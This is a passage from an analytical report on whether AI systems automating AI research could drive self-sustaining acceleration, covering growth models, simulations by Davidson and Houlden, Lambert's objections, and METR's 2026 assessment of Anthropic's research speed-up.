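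One test suggests that agents exhaust the easy gains quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. METR estimates from interviews that each further 1% improvement by human contributors costs about $2,500 in labour. The agents' results come from a single run on one program, so newer models or different problems could give different results.

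Progress can also stall if new algorithms work only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and raising A increases capability only while A is below T. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. If automated researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability stays the same because the laboratory lacks the compute to use what they found. If its compute then doubles, capability immediately rises fourfold. In this example, visible progress would stall until new chips arrived, then come in a burst.

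But laboratories may have found so many methods that suit large runs because they kept getting more chips. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as academic researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid progress on fixed compute may still be possible if research shifts toward such methods. We can't tell from the historical data how well that would work, because the leading laboratories have never had to try.

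### Delays between generations

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the AI researchers better. In a real laboratory, some discoveries help only after someone trains a new model with them.

Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, and full automation would make software progress about eight times faster. Efficiency would then double roughly every three weeks. A 100-day training run would span more than four doublings, so its methods would be badly out of date by the time it finished. A laboratory could cut the run to 25 days, but on the same chips it would have only a quarter of the training compute, which would cancel two doublings of efficiency. Better instructions and agent software don't need a new training run, so they could improve AI researchers between runs.

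Davidson and Houlden add retraining time to their model by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical accelerating case, the pace doubles after about five doublings of software without retraining and six with it, because one doubling goes toward shortening training runs. This makes little difference to their results, partly because a laboratory whose progress is slowing down has time for longer runs.

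Experiments that depend on one another cause a similar delay. If a project needs five experiments that each take a week, and the design of each depends on the previous result, the project takes at least five weeks, whether ten or ten million agents work on it. Agents can reduce this time by making each one faster or by predicting some results without running the experiments.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and argues that most models neglect it. Suppose every generation takes six months, and successive generations improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. After two years the AI is about 33,000 times as capable, but its capability remains finite at every later date. Capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If generations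 take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and even a small fixed gain from each adds up without limit.

No laboratory can shrink the time for training and testing to zero. Ord expects that faster-than-exponential progress would most likely end when the generation time can't get any shorter. This limit is a strong reason not to take the equation's infinities literally, but it is much weaker evidence about how far AI would improve before reaching it.

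### Tasks that change hands suddenly

An AI system can get steadily better at a task and still take it over all at once. In the earlier cost example, a person did a task for $1,200, while each agent attempt cost $330, including an hour of checking. The agent becomes cheaper once it succeeds more than 27.5% of the time. A laboratory that looks only at cost would therefore give these tasks to people at a 27% success rate and to agents at 28%.

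On long tasks, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise an agent's success rate. If a task has 20 steps and every one must go right, an agent that completes each step 95% of the time finishes the task in 36% of attempts. An agent that completes each step 99% of the time finishes it in 82%.

Tasks have different thresholds, so across a whole laboratory many of these jumps would merge into smoother progress. But the last tasks to be automated matter more than the early ones. In Tadepalli's model with a task elasticity of 0.5, cutting the share of tasks that only people can do from 50% to 45% raises the limit on research capacity from 4 to about 5. Cutting it from 10% to 5% raises the limit from 100 to 400. Automating tasks at an even pace could therefore increase research capacity a little at first and a great deal later, if the laboratory has enough chips to run all the newly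 automated tasks.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how large a burst would be once AI could do all AI research. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies cognitive labour by 900. Compute then stays fixed. Labour and experiments have equal weights in the median case, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, so compute never sets a hard ceiling.

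Each simulation draws four numbers at random: the initial jump in the pace of software progress, the returns to research (r), the distance to the limits of software, and the gain from adding researchers who work in parallel. Before automation, software doubles every three months, where a doubling means any improvement as useful as twice the number of AI researchers. If the initial jump is eightfold, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The simulation then repeats three steps:

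- It doubles the level of software and adds the time this took.
- It shortens the next doubling if r is above 1, or lengthens it if r is below 1.
- It lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit of software.

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to extra compute. One year of overall progress at the recent rate therefore equals two years of progress from software alone, or eight doublings.

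With every input at its median, the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress. Most of this comes from the initial jump. Software progress starts at 8 times its old pace, peaks at nearly 11 times after five months, and falls below 6 times by the end of the year. The next table shows the same calculation with one input at a time moved to the end of its range.

| Input | Range | Median | Years of progress in the first year, low end | Same, high end |
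|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2–32 times | 8 times | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 11 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6–16 | 11 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Gain from parallel labour (λ × labour's weight) | 0.15–0.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The first two inputs matter most. The gain from parallel labour hardly matters here because it only determines how strongly the pace responds when r differs from 1, and r stays close to 1 for much of the year.

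When all four inputs vary together, at least three years of progress fit into one year in 57% of simulations, and at least ten years in 18%. At least three years of progress fit into four months in 41% of simulations, and at least ten years in 12%. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI is likely to progress more than 3 times faster than in recent years for a year, and could progress more than 10 times faster. They don't expect it to progress 30 times faster without a fundamentally different way of building AI.

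The conclusion about 30 times follows from an assumption rather than the simulation results. In the simulations, software is assumed to be at most 16 years of progress from its limit, so no draw could reach 30 times. In 40% of draws, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, which also rules out a year of tenfold progress.

The distance is partly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs around 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. The gap is four orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of two to six. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude because people learn from limited, badly organised data and biology restricts how brains can work.

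Estimates of the initial jump come from several rough methods. Five AI researchers who answered a survey gave estimates equivalent to a tenfold jump in software progress when asked about the total, and a 28-fold jump when asked about each source of speed-up separately. The simulation's formula gives a 15-fold jump, which is a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers multiplied by a factor of 5.5 from their thinking 30 times as fast. Speed contributes more because, unlike adding researchers, it doesn't lead to more duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, since weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then.

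Scarce experiments could make the initial jump much smaller. If σ is 0.7 and labour and compute have equal weights, even unlimited labour speeds up research only 2.6-fold, which is near the bottom of the simulated range. The disputed value of σ therefore affects both the size of the initial jump and whether progress accelerates afterwards.

In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking over the research completely. At least ten years of progress then fit into one year in 32% of simulations, compared with 17% in matching runs without the gradual start. This version also starts with higher returns and more room for improvement, because the easy discoveries still lie ahead. Davidson and Houlden think these changes explain the increase.

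Each simulation follows a single smooth path after the initial jump. None includes separate parts that stall at different times, or a sudden discovery that opens a new line of research. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this probably makes both very fast and very slow outcomes look too rare. The percentages are most useful for showing which assumptions a year of tenfold progress would need.

### Losses at every turn

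In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI is becoming central to AI development. But he argues that friction at each turn of the self-improvement loop will prevent a burst and keep progress "more linear than exponential".

One thing that slows progress is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. People were also very excited about research on automating the choice of model designs when he was a doctoral student, but it never changed his job.

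Adding agents also has diminishing returns. A researcher who moves from one agent to three or four gains a lot, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could for 300. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert expects the final limits to be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. He adds that company leaders will keep deciding who gets the chips, and are unlikely to give agents billions of dollars of compute.

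"Linear" progress could mean that efficiency grows by the same amount each year, or that the ECI rises in a straight line. The first would require an r of about 0.38 in the labour-only equation with λ at 0.6, which is below every published range for r. The second means that effective compute grows exponentially, which is the even-steps case. Lambert doesn't choose between these meanings, and only the first would be a clear slowdown.

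The main weakness of his argument is that one of his conditions for recursive self-improvement, that the loop runs without losing efficiency, is too strict. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, the loop only needs a strength above 1 after all losses. If its strength would be 1.6 without losses, progress still accelerates after losing a quarter of that, which leaves 1.2, but slows down after losing half, which leaves 0.8. Showing that losses exist therefore isn't enough to tell whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

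The standard equation already includes some of Lambert's losses, since λ accounts for duplicated effort, and r can still be above 1. Friction would prevent acceleration only if it were larger than the estimates of r allow for or got worse as AI improved.

Some friction could also decrease. A reader commenting on Interconnects asked whether it would fade as models get better at dividing research among themselves. The limit on how many agents one person can direct seems likely to rise, since agents can direct other agents. Company leaders also have a strong reason to give agents more chips if that proves to be the fastest way to improve their models. Experiment time is harder to reduce, and it is the part of Lambert's case that best supports steady progress.

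His doubts about new paradigms also hold despite this objection. Agents may make laboratories extremely good at improving current methods and still not find the next major approach. In the two-part model, progress would then stall until people found it.

### A narrow acceleration

Even if the loop sustains itself, AI might become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into the research loop, so algorithms can improve faster and faster while progress on most other tasks slows.

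For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by about 7%. Suppose each doubling also reduces by 13% how much further efficiency gains improve broad capabilities. Then the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 7% with each doubling, even though efficiency grows faster.

Progress could speed up in only some fields if AI surpasses people at tasks with answers that a program can check, but lacks the data to learn other kinds of work. The checkable tasks include improving algorithms and much of mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine solutions to old mathematical problems and advances in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

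In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025), Lambert also saw no sign that language models were becoming far stronger than any person in one narrow field, the way DeepMind's AlphaGo did at Go. Claude's results on the small training program now look more like AlphaGo's progress, but they come from only one task, which has an unusually clear score.

A narrow acceleration would have to rely more on the chips a laboratory already owns. In the earlier example with three loops, the software loop had a strength of 0.6, and the two loops that turn revenue into more compute and data added 0.5. If better algorithms stopped making AI more useful to customers, those two loops would weaken, and the total could fall from 1.1 to as little as 0.6. Some of the extra revenue would probably remain, because AI would keep getting better at programming, which customers pay for.

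Progress on narrow tasks could also lead to broader progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. Either would help models with messy kinds of work where training data is scarce.

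## What do measurements of AI development show so far?

Researchers can't directly observe the strength of the research loop, but they can measure how fast a laboratory's models improve and examine what else changed over the same period. The most detailed attempt so far is METR's 2026 study of Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is good evidence that AI helps with AI research. But progress keeps accelerating on its own only if that help also grows fast enough, which is harder to establish.

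### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their conclusions on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents over time, and records of which employees had contributed to progress. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not about the most sensitive topics. METR takes no payment for its work, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens.

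The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when one depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report with the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

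Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

### Twice the old pace

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called the AECI. Since October 2025, its models' AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

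Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, its researchers had thought such a large acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. Most staff on the project now accept the doubling, but some disagreement remains.

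The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including models from other laboratories lowers it to 1.4.

The drop to 1.4 may be partly due to Anthropic's starting point. METR lists an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. A slow start makes a company's later progress look faster by comparison. If other laboratories had improved a third faster than Anthropic in those years, comparing Anthropic with them instead of with its own past would lower the figure from 1.9 to about 1.4.

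The estimate also depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If only the public models are counted, thezvi argues, a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate could still explain the scores.

Anthropic's own published estimates rose over the same autumn. thezvi reports that the September estimate was a speed-up of 1.5 or more, in the system card (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models, so it is better understood as an update of Anthropic's figure than as independent confirmation. The increase from 1.5 to 1.9 in two months doesn't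 mean that research sped up by that much in that time.

The AECI also measures only some of the abilities that research needs. It favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and agents do much better on those than on open-ended research, as the two rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues showed. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changed real work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

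### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps people do research and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. Their account fits Anthropic's automation index, on which Claude led about a quarter of the work in August.

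If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI supplied 80% of the added 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI therefore multiplied the overall pace by about 1.6.

AI's effect on software progress would be larger than its effect on overall progress. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so all of the acceleration must have come from other sources. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of earlier progress to software and half to compute. If that split holds for Anthropic, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast. Without AI's 80% of the increase, software progress would have become only about 1.4 times as fast, so AI would have roughly doubled its speed.

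This distinction may explain part of a disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

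These estimates are so close to two that AI's contribution can fall above or below it depending on whether one measures overall progress or software progress. The choice matters for Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

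METR also looked for bottlenecks that might soon stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. This is the most direct statement anyone with inside access has made about whether scarce experiments hold back AI research, but METR has little confidence in it. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

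Even if METR is right, its finding applies to a company whose stock of chips is growing. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, though no faster than before. Its compute for experiments and for running AI researchers may have grown faster, since its total spending on compute reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. Some of what METR attributes to AI would then also be an effect of chips, because a laboratory has to buy or divert chips to run more agents. A laboratory that stopped adding chips could face a bottleneck that METR would not expect to see at Anthropic.

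### The twelvefold reports

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain. According to Infobae, METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because faster employees don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

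People are not good at estimating how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median answer was that AI had made work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value because someone who finishes a three-hour analysis in one hour may spend the other two on charts of little value. The respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

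Controlled trials should be more reliable, but they have become hard to run. METR's first trial, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why the next trial gave an unreliable answer. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't measure time properly when developers ran several agents at once.

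Suppose, though, that the twelvefold reports were accurate. They would still be compatible with a doubled pace. In the two-input formula used earlier, with equal weights for labour and experiment compute and λ at 0.6, twelve times the labour on the same compute multiplies the pace of software progress as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
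| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 5.0 times | 2.6 times |

AI's estimated effect on software progress at Anthropic, roughly a factor of two, is closest to the row for σ = 1. This is not a measurement of σ, because METR's uncertainty covers the whole table, the twelvefold figure is probably too high, and experiment compute was growing. The comparison mainly shows that when experiments and duplicated work limit research, we should expect large gains for individuals and a modest gain for the laboratory.

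Records of finished work avoid some of the problems with opinions. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone must make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. A simple version of such a calculation treats code as one input to research. If code has a weight of one third, eight times as much of it multiplies output by 8^(1/3) = 2. This assumes the new code is as useful as the old, and the gain is again for individuals.

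In an August note from the same collection, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine whether public discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms have come faster since language models arrived. Counting discoveries doesn't require self-reports or benchmarks. But AI companies have good reason to keep their best algorithms secret, so the public count could stay flat even if their own research sped up.

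### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how much AI would have to help for acceleration to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × response of the ECI to efficiency > 1

One estimate puts the returns to research, r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. Effort grew that fast since the staff of leading laboratories and the supply of chips were each growing about threefold a year.

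The ECI rises by 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is equivalent to the earlier figure of 4.5 points per doubling. This estimate comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, so applying it to efficiency requires assuming that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in training compute does.

Acceleration sustains itself if a model that scores one ECI point higher raises research effort by at least 15% (1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Gaining one point requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient, and when r is 1, finding further gains at the same pace then takes roughly 15% more research effort. If the better model supplies that extra effort, the laboratory keeps its pace without adding people or chips.

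One estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. On this estimate, the strength of the loop is a little under 0.6, and self-sustaining acceleration needs more than 1.

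Each input can be disputed, and some of the disputes matter more than the difference between 9% and 15%. The next table changes one thing at a time, except in the second-to-last row.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain achieved per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 18% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10 times a year | 7% | 9% |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
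| Labour has a weight of one third in research | 15% | 3% |
| Twice as productive, and a weight of one third | 15% | 1.5% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

In the row with tenfold efficiency growth, which uses Ho's 2026 estimate for all stages of training, the loop is already above the threshold. But, as with the earlier estimates of r, counting laboratories' spending on data could raise the threshold again. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold a year since coding agents spread, which would also raise the threshold.

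The reported fourfold gain is almost certainly too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. They add that speeding up human work raises research output by a smaller factor, because labour is only part of research. They still use the fourfold figure because the result stays below 15% even then.

The table's last row is the best reason not to be reassured. The 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year, but self-sustaining acceleration depends on the gain from the next point. If AI barely helped at first and then quickly became useful, the recent gain could be well above the average. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The Slack polls suggest the same, though they are weak evidence. If productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, the gain would be more than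 15% per point unless the newer model scored at least four or five points higher.

### Why some estimates fall much further short

The gap between 9% and 15% is less than twofold. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates a much larger gap, calculating that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues' condition gives a similar shortfall under less optimistic assumptions. The loop needs to be about 5 times stronger if labour has a weight of one third, and about 11 times stronger if staff also became only twice as productive. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether an engineer's productivity gain counts as a gain for research as a whole.

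Spending shares offer another way to estimate the same quantity. Cunningham and colleagues derive this formula:

gain in research effort per ECI point = value of a point × AI researchers' share of research spending

The value of a point is the increase in the number of AI researchers that would help as much as a one-point better model. Work by Villalobos and Atkinson on trading training compute for running costs implies 15 to 30%. (Davidson and Houlden's guess that doubling effective compute is worth quadrupling the number of AI researchers implies about 31%.)

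Nobody outside the laboratories knows what share of their research budgets they spend on running AI researchers. If it were 10%, one more ECI point would raise research effort by only 1.5 to 3%, again 5 to 10 times less than the 15% needed. To reach 15%, laboratories would have to spend half of their research budgets on running AI researchers at the high end of the 15 to 30% range, and all of them at the low end. That range is based on models from 2023 or earlier and could be higher now. The share of spending could also grow quickly, since OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise for internal coding.

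### A doubled pace that fades, and one that grows

METR's doubling and Cunningham and colleagues' 9% measure different things, and both could be right. To see how, suppose AI has just doubled a laboratory's pace and the laboratory then stops adding chips and staff. What happens next depends on how much each further ECI point helps. In this table, r is 1, λ is 0.6, and the pace before AI was 1.

| ECI points gained since the doubling | Pace if each point adds 9% | Pace if each adds 15% | Pace if each adds 25% |
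|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

All three laboratories look the same on the day of the measurement. In the first, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and after 20 points the laboratory is slower than it was before AI. Only the third keeps accelerating on its own.

Real laboratories keep adding chips and staff, so a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still keep progress indefinitely faster than those inputs alone would. With a loop strength of 0.56, the previous section's formula for growing inputs gives a pace 2.3 times as fast. This calibration is below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, but it predicts about as much acceleration as METR measured. The match is partly luck, because the fourfold gain it relies on is probably too high.

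The loop looks weaker on METR's own numbers. If the pace would be about 1.2 without AI and is 1.9 with it, the formula gives a strength of about 0.4. This assumes that the pace has settled. If the loop recently became much stronger, Anthropic's pace could have kept rising past 1.9, and METR does report signs that some growth rates have risen further.

A second measurement in 2027 would help, though it could still be hard to interpret. If the pace stayed near 1.9 while chips and staff grew as before, the loop's strength would probably be well below 1. If the pace rose to 4 or 5, the loop's strength might have passed 1, or it might only have risen to 0.8 as AI took over more tasks. Growth in chips would make it hard to tell which had happened. The clearest test would be for a laboratory to keep its chips and staff constant for a year, but no leading company has a reason to do that voluntarily.

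A shortage of experiments would also reduce the gain per ECI point. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, 1% more labour at first raises research effort by 0.5%. Once labour has grown twelvefold, another 1% raises research effort by only 0.26%, so each improvement in the models helps about half as much. If the gain per point kept rising at a laboratory whose experiment compute grew slowly, that would be strong evidence against a compute bottleneck.

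Most forecasters didn't expect even this much acceleration so early. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8%. The ECI rises by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, so a pace of 1.9 means Anthropic's effective compute was growing almost twice as fast as before. About a year after the forecast, one company had therefore gone nearly half the way from the old growth rate to triple that rate. The forecasters may still be right that tripling by 2029 is unlikely, because going the rest of the way would require either a stronger loop or much faster growth in chips.

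### Figures only the laboratories have

Most of the uncertainty in these calculations comes from numbers that AI companies could look up. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like the companies to publish:

| Data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency grows |
| Efficiency gains measured in models of several sizes | Whether better algorithms need larger training runs |
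| Research staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately | How fast human research effort grows |
| Spending on experiments, by field and year | How much experiments limit research |
| Spending on running AI researchers | How much a better model adds to research effort |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | How fast all research effort grows |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI contributes by itself |
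| Results of people, agents and mixed teams on real training problems, by cost | Where AI can replace researchers |

The price index is harder to construct than it sounds, because chips get cheaper and wages don't. If a company's total spending doubled, the amount of research could double, triple or hardly change, depending on what the company bought. No existing index fits this mix of chips and labor.

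Cunningham and colleagues would prefer to estimate σ with randomised trials like those Ho and Whitfill propose. These trials would be cheaper with AI agents as the labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey is worth doing, but doubling staff or chips is too small a change to reveal much about σ. With equal weights, twice the researchers on the same compute raises research effort 1.38 times if σ is 0.7, 1.41 times if it is 1 and 1.46 times if it is 2. No manager could tell these apart. The answers would be more useful for estimating the weights, because a manager who expects far more from doubling the chips than from doubling the staff is implying that labour has a small weight in that laboratory. To estimate σ, managers would have to imagine ten times the researchers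 on the same compute, which raises research effort 2.4, 3.2 or 4.3 times, respectively. Anthropic's staff may soon be able to answer that question from experience, if their agents have multiplied their labour by close to twelve.
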